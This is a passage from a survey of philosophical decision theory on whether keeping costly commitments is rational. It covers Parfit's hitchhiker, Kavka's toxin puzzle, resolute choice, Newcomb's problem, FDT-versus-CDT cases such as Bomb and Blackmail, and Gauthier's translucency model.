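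Gauthier later stopped using S as a premise and argued for G directly. Parfit thinks that Gauthier still argued mainly that people would benefit from believing G, and that this is the wrong kind of support for it. Suppose a demon rewards everyone who believes that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. People would have a good practical reason to acquire this belief, but the reward would be no evidence that it was true. Gauthier had himself discussed such a demon, and agreed that it could be rational to hold false beliefs about rationality.

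S also gives much of the advice that Gauthier wanted. A hitchhiker who accepts S should make herself trustworthy in the desert if she can, since that is her best available act. She will then expect to pay in the city, and will think that paying is irrational even though it was rational to become someone who would pay. G also implies that she should become trustworthy, but it implies that paying is rational too.

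### The toxin puzzle

If the hitchhiker thinks that paying would be irrational, she may not be able to form the intention to pay. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, isolates this difficulty by making a reward depend only on an intention. A billionaire shows the agent a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will check her intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and by 10 a.m. she will know whether it is in her account.

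At first she plans to form the intention to drink and then change her mind after midnight. But someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. Her son suggests hiring a hitman to kill her, or signing away her fortune to her least favourite political party, if she fails to drink. Her daughter, a lawyer, reports that the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. Finally she hopes that drinking is correlated with winning, as taking one box is correlated with finding a million in it. Her nephew, a private investigator, finds that nobody has received the offer before. In an alternative version, he finds that past winners drank less often than past losers.

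Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the scanner detects what she intends at midnight and does not forecast what she will do. If she sincerely intends to drink the toxin and later changes her mind, the scanner was still correct and she keeps the million. Refusing the toxin is therefore not evidence that she failed to win, and the puzzle isolates the connection between an intention and the reasons for carrying it out.

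Kavka concludes that she can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting. The million gives her a reason to *intend* to drink, but she has no reason to drink. If intending were just giving herself an order, she could give it at midnight. But people can't intend something just because they would be paid to intend it, any more than they can believe something just because they would be paid to believe it.

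Gauthier accepts that a rational person can't intend to do what she expects to be irrational, but he argues that drinking would be rational. She would be better off with the million and a day's illness than with neither, so it is rational for her to commit herself to drinking. Tomorrow she should consider only the acts that fit this commitment, so drinking will be rational. She can foresee this tonight, and so she can form the intention.

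Gauthier offers a comparison for those who find this mad. Suppose the billionaire would accept a physical guarantee. The agent could spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth, and a timer would release the toxin in the morning. Most people would think a million dollars worth both the bad night and the illness. Simply making up her mind to drink gets her the same million without the bad night, so he thinks it must be rational too. But the strapped-down agent has no choice in the morning, while the agent who has only made up her mind can still put the vial down. The comparison shows that a firm intention would spare her the night on the couch, but not that she has a reason to drink once she is free not to.

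### Bratman and regret

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2009) wants to explain why people should often stick to their plans, without concluding that they should drink the toxin. He starts from how plans help people organise their activities over time and coordinate them with other people's. An agent who reconsidered every decision as soon as her preferences shifted would lose these benefits.

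Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two positions that Bratman rejects. On *sophistication*, the agent should form only intentions she expects to be rational to carry out, given how she will rank her options when the time comes. Its weakness is that it lets her give in to temptation. On *strong resolution*, she should act on the ranking she had when she made the resolution, which makes her like a machine locked into its plan. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, reports the same complaint, that resolution leaves people unable to change their choices when their rankings change.

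Bratman adds a *no-regret condition*. The agent should stick to a resolution if, once the plan is complete, she would be glad she had stuck to it and would regret it if she had not. Suppose a student resolves in the evening to get up at six and revise, but at six she would rather stay in bed. By the afternoon she would be glad to have got up and sorry to have slept, so she should get up.

The toxin drinker fails this test. By the evening she will have been ill for hours and gained nothing she didn't already have at 10 a.m., and she would have had nothing to regret if she had not drunk the toxin. The hitchhiker fails it too, unless she values honesty for its own sake. On her way home from the cash machine, she will be glad that she was the sort of person who would pay, but she will still be $1,000 poorer. Bratman's condition therefore separates resisting temptation from keeping faith with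 a judge, because the student later endorses her plan, while the hitchhiker wishes she had been able to escape hers.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, reads Bratman as sympathetic to Kavka. Bratman thinks the million gives the agent a reason to *cause* herself to intend to drink, which he distinguishes from a reason to intend to drink. He does concede a little to Gauthier. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he defends people who carry out a plan out of good habit, without reconsidering it. He limits this defence to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", which is following a rule when one can see that breaking it would be better. The defence might cover a hitchhiker who paid without a second thought, but it would not cover one who stood at the machine and worked out what she could save.

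### Resolute choice

The best-known defence of the position that Bratman rejects is Edward McClennen's. As Levy explains, McClennen distinguishes three ways of planning. A *myopic* planner considers only what she wants now and forgets that she will want something else later. A *sophisticated* planner predicts what she will want and chooses only plans that she will later carry out. A *resolute* planner adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she adopted it.

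A sophisticated hitchhiker must bind herself or stay in the desert. If a binding contract costs her $200, she gets home with $998,800. A resolute hitchhiker needs no contract and gets home with $999,000. McClennen sees the choice as a coordination problem between the agent's earlier and later selves, and resolute agents solve it more cheaply.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks why an agent should keep to her resolution when her preferences haven't changed and she already has what she made it to get. He adds that resolving to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma leaves a player open to exploitation if the other player makes no such resolution. The second objection doesn't apply to the hitchhiker, since the driver has already done her part. The first does, and the $200 that resolute agents save doesn't answer it, because the saving is a reason for the hitchhiker to want to be resolute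 while she is in the desert, which she already knew from S.

### Commitments that leave the agent worse off

By 1994 Gauthier no longer thought every profitable disposition justified the acts that came from it. According to MacIntosh (2022), one condition Gauthier then accepted was that acting on an intention is never rational if the agent expects to end up worse off than if she had never formed it. Gauthier adds that nobody who accepts this can commit herself to an act she already expects to leave her worse off than if she had made no commitment.

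The agent compares keeping her commitment with never having made one, and ignores how much better off she would be if she broke it. A hitchhiker who pays is still far better off than if she had been unable to commit herself, so she should pay. The toxin drinker has a million dollars and a day's illness instead of neither, so she should drink. But if an agent's threat fails, carrying it out would usually leave her worse off than if she had never made it. Suppose Alice threatened to beat up Bob if he stole from her, and he stole anyway. She has already lost her property, and carrying out the threat would only add the harm from a fight.

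This gives Gauthier a reason to treat assurances and threats differently, which updateless decision theory lacks. The same test would excuse the agent from paying in counterfactual mugging, because paying after heads leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never been disposed to pay. Unlike an updateless agent, Gauthier's agent counts only how her life has actually gone. This is his treatment of single commitments only, and he introduces more complex rules for standing policies.

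The restriction lets the first castaway hand over his coconut, but not the castaway whose disposition once saved him, because without that disposition he would have died even earlier. Gauthier also allows an agent to change her mind when the situation turns out significantly different from the one she reasonably expected. A castaway might plead that he never foresaw someone making a suicidal threat over a coconut in a momentary lapse. The hitchhiker has no such excuse, because the city, the cash machine and the $1,000 are exactly what she expected. This is a promising way to separate the two cases, but it won't help a castaway who foresaw such lapses and decided that ignoring threats was worth the risk.

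### Changing what the agent wants

MacIntosh asks what a disposition to cooperate could be. It might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or the effect of hypnosis, that makes the hitchhiker pay whatever she wants at the time. That would explain why she pays, but it wouldn't give her a reason to pay. Or it might be a change in her preferences, so that she wants to keep faith more than she wants the $1,000. Then she would have a reason to pay, but the disposition would no longer constrain her, since she would be doing what she most wanted.

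MacIntosh recommends changing one's preferences. Suppose that in the desert the hitchhiker comes to care about keeping faith with people who trust her, and that doing so is worth $1,500 to her. Paying $1,000 in the city is then rational by the standard account, because she gains more than she gives up. In effect, the cost *c* is now below zero. He makes the preference conditional. She wants to cooperate only with people who have a similar preference, so nobody can exploit her for having it.

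A new preference is also more stable than a mere policy. In his 1991 paper, MacIntosh argues that if rational agents act on whatever disposition it pays to have, the hitchhiker should drop her trustworthiness once the driver has let her out of the car. If she had made it irrevocable, the principle would require her to do something impossible. But if her preferences have changed, she has no motive to change them back, because becoming a cheat would be a loss by the standard of what she now wants.

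The proposal works only for people who can acquire preferences because they would be useful. MacIntosh admits that someone who can't come to care about fairness could cooperate only through a mechanism, and that her cooperation would not be rational. The toxin puzzle shows how demanding this requirement is. Kavka mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person could win the million by promising herself to drink the toxin, but Kavka stipulates that the agent isn't such a person. The agent would have to become one before midnight without hypnosis, which may be no easier than directly forming the intention to drink.

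MacIntosh's solution is the least controversial of these because it doesn't change the standard account of rational action. For the same reason, it gives up Gauthier's claim. It doesn't make paying rational for a hitchhiker who reaches the city still preferring to keep the money.

### Which earlier standpoint should bind?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses an example to test whether earlier reasons to commit to an act make the act itself rational. An eccentric called Ed offers ten million dollars to anyone who presses a button. Whoever presses it will be disposed, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of their own hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!". A woman presses it and goes home, where her roommate shouts "Eureka!". Carlsmith leans towards thinking that tearing out her hair would not be rational. He thinks it matters that Ed paid her for pressing the button and made no prediction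 about what she would do afterwards.

Now suppose that she turned Ed down, so she doesn't have the ten million when her roommate shouts the word. It would have been rational for her to acquire the disposition. If that were enough to make the act rational, she should tear out her hair even though she would gain nothing by it. And if merely possible offers also counted, everyone else who hears the word should tear out their hair too, since Ed could have made the offer to any of them.

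Gauthier's later account handles these cases better than his earlier one. It restricts an agent to acts that are compatible with what she has actually done, and an act is compatible if she could have intended it all along. In his example, someone can buy a ticket to Boston with no intention of using it, so staying at home is compatible with having bought it. Likewise, the agent could have pressed Ed's button while hoping to resist its effects, so she may leave her hair alone. But the hitchhiker could not have given a sincere assurance while intending to break it, so if she gave one, it limits what she may now consider.

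That answer covers only commitments people have actually made. Under Gauthier's moral theory, people should also follow principles they *would* have agreed to in a bargain that never took place. Carlsmith objects that each person would have agreed to countless things in one imaginary situation or another, including Ed's offer, so Gauthier needs to explain why this bargain has authority over someone who cares only about her own interests.

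Updateless decision theory faces a related difficulty, because it relies on the agent's beliefs before any observation. In a puzzle, the description of the problem supplies those beliefs. But as Carlsmith points out, real people already know a great deal and have no obvious starting point to return to. The hitchhiker who gave her word in the desert has an unusually clear starting point. She would lack one if she had slept through the ride and never promised anything, even if the driver had picked her up because she had an honest face.

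### From the plan to the act

For the hitchhiker who did promise, the disagreement is over whether paying must be rational if being committed to pay is rational. Gauthier defended a similar inference about nuclear deterrence. The philosopher David Lewis had agreed that it could be rational to intend to retaliate, but denied that retaliating would be rational. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires.

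Parfit answers that the intention to retaliate is enough to keep the enemy away, and the disposition to pay is enough to get the hitchhiker a lift. On his view, her payment is an unwelcome side effect, which she can expect and even accept in advance without thinking it rational. This is less convincing when the judge predicts the act itself, because the hitchhiker can't be disposed to pay in exactly these circumstances and then refuse. But that shows only that someone with the disposition will pay, not that she has good reason to.

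Gauthier judges the whole course of intending to drink and then drinking by comparing its results with those of doing neither. Levy argues that he should judge the drinking the same way, by comparing its results with those of not drinking, and that the drinking is then irrational. Levy finds no argument in Gauthier for judging the act only as part of the whole course. A rational course of action may include an irrational act, just as it was rational for the man with the robber in his house to go mad.

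Gauthier gives a reason, though not a proof, for evaluating an agent's whole way of deliberating before her individual acts. He thinks that his opponents treat action too much like belief. Each belief can be judged by whether it is true, so it makes sense to call a useful belief false. He sees no equivalent standard for each act. An agent deliberates to make her life go well, so he judges a way of deliberating by everything that results from using it, including the assurances it enables her to give. An act is then rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it. He admits that the rival view involves no formal contradiction, but objects that it makes rational deliberation defeat its own purpose and that an account without this defect is available.

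Parfit and Levy can agree with Gauthier about which way of deliberating it is best to have. They deny that the benefits of deliberating that way give the hitchhiker a reason to pay once she is at the cash machine, because she already has those benefits and will keep them whatever she does. Gauthier has shown that she should want to be someone who counts those benefits as reasons. To show that they are reasons, he has to assume that an act's rationality depends on the rationality of the way of deliberating that produced it, which his critics reject.

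## Do agents who keep faith really do better, and would that prove them rational?

Gauthier's critics mostly concede that trustworthy people end up better off. Some defenders of keeping faith think this settles the argument. They argue that decision theory is supposed to help people get what they want, so a theory is only as good as the results its followers get.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, two contestants have just faced Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor. Erica took one box and Chloe took both. Chloe points out that Erica would be $1,000 richer if she had taken both, whatever the predictor had foreseen. Erica agrees, but asks, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" One-boxers win far more on average, and everyone knows this beforehand, so she doubts that the right theory of how to pursue one's goals could be one whose followers foreseeably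 do worse.

The best-known answer comes from David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have the million, because it was not in the box when they chose. In his view, they are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He called this money a "pre-reward" to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes it.

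Lewis wanted to show that one-boxers have to accept this reply. If a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich on anyone's view of rationality, the one-boxers' wealth wouldn't prove them rational. So he imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave the million only for people whose choice is irrational by the evidentialist's standards. But the story contradicts itself. Suppose that taking both boxes is evidentially irrational. The predictor then rewards people who take both, so learning that one will take both is excellent news, and taking both is evidentially rational after all. The same contradiction arises if taking one box is the irrational choice.

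An evidentialist can therefore never expect, when she chooses, that the rational choice will leave her poorer. Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff, since the evidentialist can consistently take the one-boxers' wealth as proof that she is right, while the causalist can consistently deny that it proves anything. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also argues that the argument ends in deadlock.

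When both boxes are transparent, the evidentialist can no longer argue that she does better than the causalist. Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that both then tend to end up poor, so a follower of some third theory can ask both of them why they aren't rich. Lewis's proof doesn't help the evidentialist here, because it concerns what she expects as she chooses, and by then she can see that the box is empty.

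Greene also thinks causalists should stop saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards people he expects to take one box, whether or not that choice is rational. If causalists are right about what is rational, they should accept that rational people do worse in this problem.

### Two ways to measure success

Whether people who keep faith do better depends on which people we compare. Suppose 10,000 hitchhikers who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse each meet a driver who can predict with 99% accuracy whether a hitchhiker will pay.

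| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Number who reach the city | 9,900 | 100 |
| What each of them ends with | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average for all 10,000 | $989,010 | $10,000 |

Among people who reach the cash machine, those who refuse to pay end up $1,000 ahead of those who pay. But if we include everyone who started in the desert, those who would pay are $979,010 ahead on average. A causalist compares people who are in the same situation, while a defender of FDT also counts how their dispositions got them into it.

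Schwarz accepts both sets of figures. He agrees that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent should look at its results over its whole lifetime. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well its advice works across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them. By that test, selfish causalists generally do better than selfish followers of FDT. A commenter on his post objects that causalists do better in the less likely situations, so FDT does better overall once each situation is weighted by its probability. Schwarz replies that he can't prove his test is the better one.

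In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between several measures of success: what an agent gets over her life, what she would get on average if she faced one problem repeatedly, and what she would get in other possible worlds. He thinks they have confused a *criterion of rightness*, which says what makes an act right, with a *decision procedure*, a method for choosing. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player will do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria for judging acts, so if FDT is a procedure that agents benefit from following, it is not a rival to either theory.

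Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be strange if the rational theory were not the one whose followers do better. They say that anyone would be glad to hear their daughter followed functional decision theory (FDT), because she would get more of what she wanted. If some other theory were correct, they argue, her parents would have to hide the textbooks from her in case she adopted it and did worse. MacAskill answers that which theory her parents should hope she follows depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, her parents would hope she followed any other theory. He adds that nobody could constantly do the calculations for any of these theories, so the best procedure for a real person would consist mostly of rules of thumb.

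He himself proposes judging everything, including acts, dispositions and people, by its causal consequences. On this view, it can be right to become someone who pays drivers even though each payment is wrong. This is much the same as Parfit's position on Gauthier. *coherent care*, a LessWrong post, calls it a "compatibilist reconciliation" of the two kinds of theory and sets out to argue against it.

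Updateless decision theory does have a precise measure of success, since it scores policies by the agent's original beliefs. MacAskill objects with the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tried both and found that she prefers hummus. By her original beliefs, avocado is the better choice, yet she should obviously have the hummus. A commenter replies that this gets the theory wrong, because by her original beliefs the best policy would have been to try both and then choose the one she liked, and following that policy now means having the hummus.

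### Fair and unfair judges

A judge can make any theory look good by rewarding its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The rule does badly in most problems, but its followers would get rich if a predictor rewarded them and punished everybody else. *The Dick Kick'em Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, describes a mind-reader who leaves a person alone if she believes in one decision theory and kicks her if she believes in another. The post concludes that no theory can be better than all others if such mind-readers exist, and that Newcomb's problem is the same setup with a small game added.

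Yudkowsky and Soares exclude these judges by comparing theories only on *fair* problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem, and not on how she reaches her decision. Newcomb's predictor meets this condition because he rewards anyone who is going to take one box. A commenter on *The Dick Kick'em Paradox* gives the example of someone who has no theory but hates touching transparent boxes, and so would get the million. The driver is fair too, since he only wants to know whether he will get his $1,000. But a judge who rewards people in one problem for what they would do in a different one is unfair, and so is Schwarz's vengeful demon.

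The post's author objects that Newcomb's predictor acts before the agent does, so he must be punishing her for her beliefs. Another commenter compares the predictor to police officers who arrest a man for making death threats. The man has only spoken, but they arrest him because of what he seems likely to do. They would be punishing opinions if they arrested someone for handing out pamphlets that criticised the government.

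The condition is hard to state exactly, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit. In their example, a judge has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Although the judge looks only at acts, the FDT agent always loses, while agents who follow other theories may win. It seems fair to compare her result with how a causalist would do against a copy of *himself*, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to turn this idea into a general rule.

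Schwarz finds a deeper problem in the words "depends only on". If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often beat FDT on fair problems. And a causalist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because what she gets depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control. It is fair only if the prediction counts as depending on her choice in the sense that FDT uses and she rejects. The fairness condition is a good answer to someone who compares the driver to a mind-reader with a grudge, but it gives a causalist no reason to care about the average for everyone who started in the desert.

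The same difficulty affects comparisons over many problems. Daniel Hintze (2014), in *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*, says that one decision procedure dominates another if it does well on every problem where the other does well, and also on some where the other does badly. He argues that timeless decision theory dominates both CDT and EDT, and that updateless decision theory dominates timeless decision theory. Comparing procedures over a whole class of problems answers the suspicion that someone rigged a single case. But Hintze defines doing well as having a higher expected utility *before* the agent enters the problem, a measure that causalists reject.

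### Testing theories like medicines

Greene argues for that measure on the grounds that decision theorists should test theories by their results, as pharmacologists test drugs. He takes the idea partly from Thomas Schelling, who discussed a game in which two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to favour either answer, so players who follow it choose at random and win half the time. Most people say "heads" and win more often. Schelling thought the rational rule was whichever worked best, whatever explained its success.

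Greene's method is to describe what the agent believes, imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and work out the average result of each option. The experimenter also has to decide what to vary. If he varies the agent's *act* and holds fixed everything it can't cause, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, whether or not the boxes are transparent. If he varies the *theory* she follows, the prediction changes too, and theories that recommend one-boxing do far better in both versions. In the smoking problem, neither her act nor her theory affects whether she has the lesion, so she should smoke. Greene therefore reaches the same verdicts as FDT in these cases without having to suppose anything impossible.

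He varies theories because he finds it odd to treat rationality as a handicap. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want. Among people who don't differ in these ways, he thinks those who tend to do best should be the most rational.

By this standard, Greene finds fault with earlier theories that also recommend keeping faith. McClennen's resolute agent takes both boxes if she first hears of Newcomb's predictor after he has made his prediction, because she had no earlier chance to make a resolution. Meacham's agent follows the plan that looked best before she had any evidence. But if the predictor makes his prediction at noon on 1 July 2017, the best plan depends on whether that time has passed, and it is hard to say what someone with no evidence should believe about the date. In his dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene had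 proposed his own rule, *inceptive maximization*, under which an agent follows the plan that would have had the best expected results at the beginning.

A causalist can accept every result of these experiments, because they show that following a one-boxing theory makes people richer, which she never denied. They can't show whether to compare agents by varying their acts or their theories, so Greene's case depends on his claim that rationality shouldn't be a handicap. The causalist can reply that an empty box is the kind of bad luck he wanted to remove. If Chloe and Erica had both faced full boxes, Chloe would have finished $1,000 ahead.

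Greene has a good answer to the charge about luck. Chloe's box was empty *because of* how she makes decisions, so an experimenter who removed that difference would be removing an effect of what he was testing, like testing a blood pressure drug only on patients whose blood pressure ended up the same. This defends Greene's way of measuring a theory's effects, but it doesn't answer the causalist's objection that a theory can have good effects and still give bad advice. The example of the demon who rewards people for believing in pink bow ties raises the same doubt.

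### A bomb in the box

If the driver misjudges a hitchhiker, the hitchhiker at least has nothing to pay. MacAskill describes a problem called Bomb, in which the judge's mistake leaves the agent to suffer the harm without getting the benefit. She must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. He makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion times. He left a note saying that he put the bomb in the left box because he predicted she would take the right one. She is the last person in the universe, with a happy life ahead of her, and nobody will ever predict her behaviour again.

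Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT implies that she should take the left box, which contains the bomb. An agent who would take the left box almost always finds it empty and saves the $100 that an agent who would take the right box always pays. Taking the left box therefore has the better average outcome unless she values avoiding that death at more than $100 trillion trillion. If she values her life at $10 million, the left box still has the better average with a much less accurate predictor, as long as it makes this mistake less than once in 100,000 times.

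MacAskill thinks this violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, a principle he thinks any plausible theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what situation she is in and what each act would get her should choose the act that gets her the most. She doesn't need to calculate expected utility, because no uncertainty is left.

Guaranteed Payoffs rules out far more than taking the bomb. The hitchhiker at the cash machine also knows where she is and what each act will get her, so under this principle she should keep her $1,000. People should also back out of bets they have lost. Suppose a reliable predictor offers someone $2 if she calls a coin toss correctly, in return for $1 if she doesn't. Nobody can make her pay, but he will pay her only if he predicts that she would have paid him had she lost. If she is someone who pays, she gains 50 cents on average. If she follows Guaranteed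 Payoffs, she would refuse to pay after losing, so the predictor will give her nothing when she wins. Readers who think she or the hitchhiker should pay will want a narrower explanation of why it is wrong to take the bomb.

Defenders of FDT reply that its followers almost never encounter the bomb. A commenter on MacAskill's essay argues that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that agents should be judged by how they do across everything that could happen along the way. On this view, criticising FDT because one agent burns is like criticising a bet at excellent odds because it lost.

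The comparison with betting leaves out that the agent in front of the bomb can still save her life for $100, whereas a gambler who has lost usually can't get her stake back. Pointing out that the agent's situation is rare doesn't help much either, because MacAskill can reply, as the causalist could when she reached the city, that an unusual choice is still a real one.

Another commenter asks what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, the prediction depended only on what the agent would do with an empty box. Her best policy is then to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb, so under updateless theory she should also pay the $100 when she sees the bomb. If the simulation saw a bomb, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation herself. A selfish agent might reason that her choice can hurt her only if she is real, and so take the right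 box. This reasoning is incompatible with updateless theory, under which she in effect cares about her copies as well as herself. The commenter thinks this version of the argument succeeds against applying updateless theory to human beings.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* applies its idea of cooperating with one's past self to a variant of Bomb, but saving $100 is a weak reason to keep to a plan when doing so means burning to death.

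### Blackmail

Bomb is an extreme case of a more familiar problem. In Schwarz's Blackmail, a man has a secret that would ruin him if it came out, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1. She would suffer too if the secret came out, so she threatens only people she expects to pay, and her predictions are extremely accurate but not perfect. The man is certain that he will never be in such a position again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks the man would be insane not to pay. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that this man is already being blackmailed, so he can no longer choose not to be.

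In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop a computer program that will otherwise do $1,000,000 of damage to both her and her victim. Suppose she threatens everyone who would pay and mistakenly threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse. Then 10,000 people who would pay lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. Among 10,000 who would refuse, nine lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in total. Those who would refuse therefore lose $100 less on average, although each of the nine could have saved $999,000 by paying.

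If she made the mistake more than once in a thousand times, FDT would recommend paying. Demanding only $1, with the same damage threatened, makes refusal look especially foolish, but FDT then recommends refusing only if her mistakes are rarer than one in a million.

Schwarz admits that he can't prove his verdict from premises both sides accept. A commenter on his post passes on a reply from LessWrong, which is that the blackmailed man shouldn't assume he is real. He might be a hypothetical person the blackmailer is considering, and if he refuses, he probably is. Schwarz says that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He seems right if the blackmailer only forms an opinion of her victim's character, since that doesn't create a second person who could wonder whether he is real. The LessWrong reply is stronger if she runs a detailed simulation.

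Schwarz would prefer to protect people from blackmail by giving them different desires. A man who is too proud to submit would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay her. He most wants to refuse, so refusing is rational under CDT, and blackmailers who can see his pride leave him alone. MacIntosh solves the hitchhiker's problem in the same way. Schwarz accepts that such a person would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem practically never arises.

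### Procreation

Unlike the cases so far, Schwarz's Procreation has no judge who responds to what this particular agent would do. A man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make his life miserable. But he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a good chance he would never have been born. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives in this case than causalists do.

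FDT's advice depends heavily on how likely he is to share his father's reasoning. Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 10, and never existing 0. Let *s* be the chance that he would not have been born if FDT had advised against children. FDT then values not having children at 100 × (1 − *s*) and having them at 10, so it recommends having them only if *s* is above 0.9, and a vague suspicion about his father would not justify a figure that high.

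A commenter replies that the story is incoherent. If each man in the family had children only because his own father had reasoned the same way, the explanation goes back forever, and a first father would have had no such reason. If the connection is only probable, the commenter adds, FDT benefits its followers by making them more likely to exist. Schwarz says he always meant the connection to be only probable, and he can't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better. The averages do depend on whom one counts. Among people who exist, those who decide against children are happier, but FDT has the better average if one also counts people who were never born, at a value of zero.

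The example relies on the agent treating his choice as settling what other users of the same procedure do, a feature peculiar to FDT and its close relatives. Greene's approach doesn't share it. A theory that a man adopts during his life can't have caused anything before he was born, so an experiment on his theory should hold his father's decision fixed. Greene says an experiment that varied such earlier events would test what produced the agent rather than how rationally he decides.

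### Which theories do the cases count against?

MacAskill has two further objections that apply to FDT because it relies on algorithms. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever an ordinary one would not, and omits it wherever an ordinary one would. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive" there. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which function they compute. If so, nothing settles whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm, and FDT can't give any advice until that is settled.

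MacAskill's other objection is that FDT draws a sharp line where there is none. If a lesion affects both an agent's choice and the contents of the box, the two are merely correlated, so under FDT she should take both boxes. If somebody examines the lesion, works out what she will do and fills the box accordingly, then under FDT she should presumably take only one. MacAskill describes a series of cases in between, in which the observer understands less and less of what he is doing. Somewhere in the series, a tiny change in the observer must reverse FDT's advice. A defender can reply that every theory has points at which a small change reverses its advice, but the options are usually almost equally good at such points. That can be true of FDT only if one process can depend on another to a *degree*, and FDT has no agreed way of measuring that.

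Bomb and Blackmail don't involve these difficulties. Both cases count against any theory on which an agent should carry out the policy that looked best beforehand, whether or not the theory mentions algorithms. The table compares four theories. It assumes that Meacham's agent considers only what her plan could cause and starts out believing that any prediction is still to come. It also assumes that Gauthier's agent has committed herself to whatever FDT recommends.

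| | CDT | FDT | Meacham's cohesive theory | Gauthier's later view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker in the city | Keep the money | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Bomb | Pay $100 | Take the bomb | Take the bomb | Pay $100 |
| Blackmail for $1 | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Procreation | No children | Children | No children | No children |

Gauthier's later view gives answers many people would find natural. His agent pays the driver, but she doesn't have to burn or be ruined, because he makes an exception for commitments that leave her worse off.

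But she can't defend these answers by pointing to her average results. Greene notes that Gauthier's later view works well when an agent has to give assurances but badly when threats are involved. An accurate predictor foresees that she will pay $100 to avoid the bomb, so he puts one there. A blackmailer foresees that she will give in, so he threatens her. She does worse on average than a follower of FDT in both cases. If paying the driver is rational because agents who pay do better on average, then taking the bomb should also be rational. To pay the driver but refuse the bomb, she has to say that she pays him because he actually saved her life, which the predictor did not do.

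## Does trustworthiness pay when character can be read only in part?

Gauthier thought that people are *translucent*, meaning that others read their dispositions better than chance but make mistakes. How accurate those readings must be for trustworthiness to be worthwhile depends partly on the stakes, as it did in the driver's case. In Gauthier's model it also depends on how many people are trustworthy. The driver judges the hitchhiker, but Gauthier's agents judge each other, so a trustworthy person can also lose by trusting a cheat.

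### Gauthier's condition

Two strangers meet once and play a prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier scales the payoffs so that exploiting the other player is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth *u*″ and mutual betrayal is worth a smaller amount, *u*′. The model needs three more numbers:

- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate. If they don't, both betray.
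- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer trusts him and gets exploited. Otherwise, both betray.

Everyone can count on *u*′, so the two types differ only in what they gain or lose relative to it:

Constrained maximizer: *u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′

Straightforward maximizer: *u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′)

The constrained maximizer gains *u*″ − *u*′ when she and a fellow constrained maximizer recognise each other, and loses *u*′ when a straightforward maximizer takes her in. The straightforward maximizer gains 1 − *u*′ whenever he exploits someone. Constraint pays if the first total is larger, which rearranges to

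*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

The first term on the right compares the temptation to exploit with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects losses to straightforward maximizers and grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

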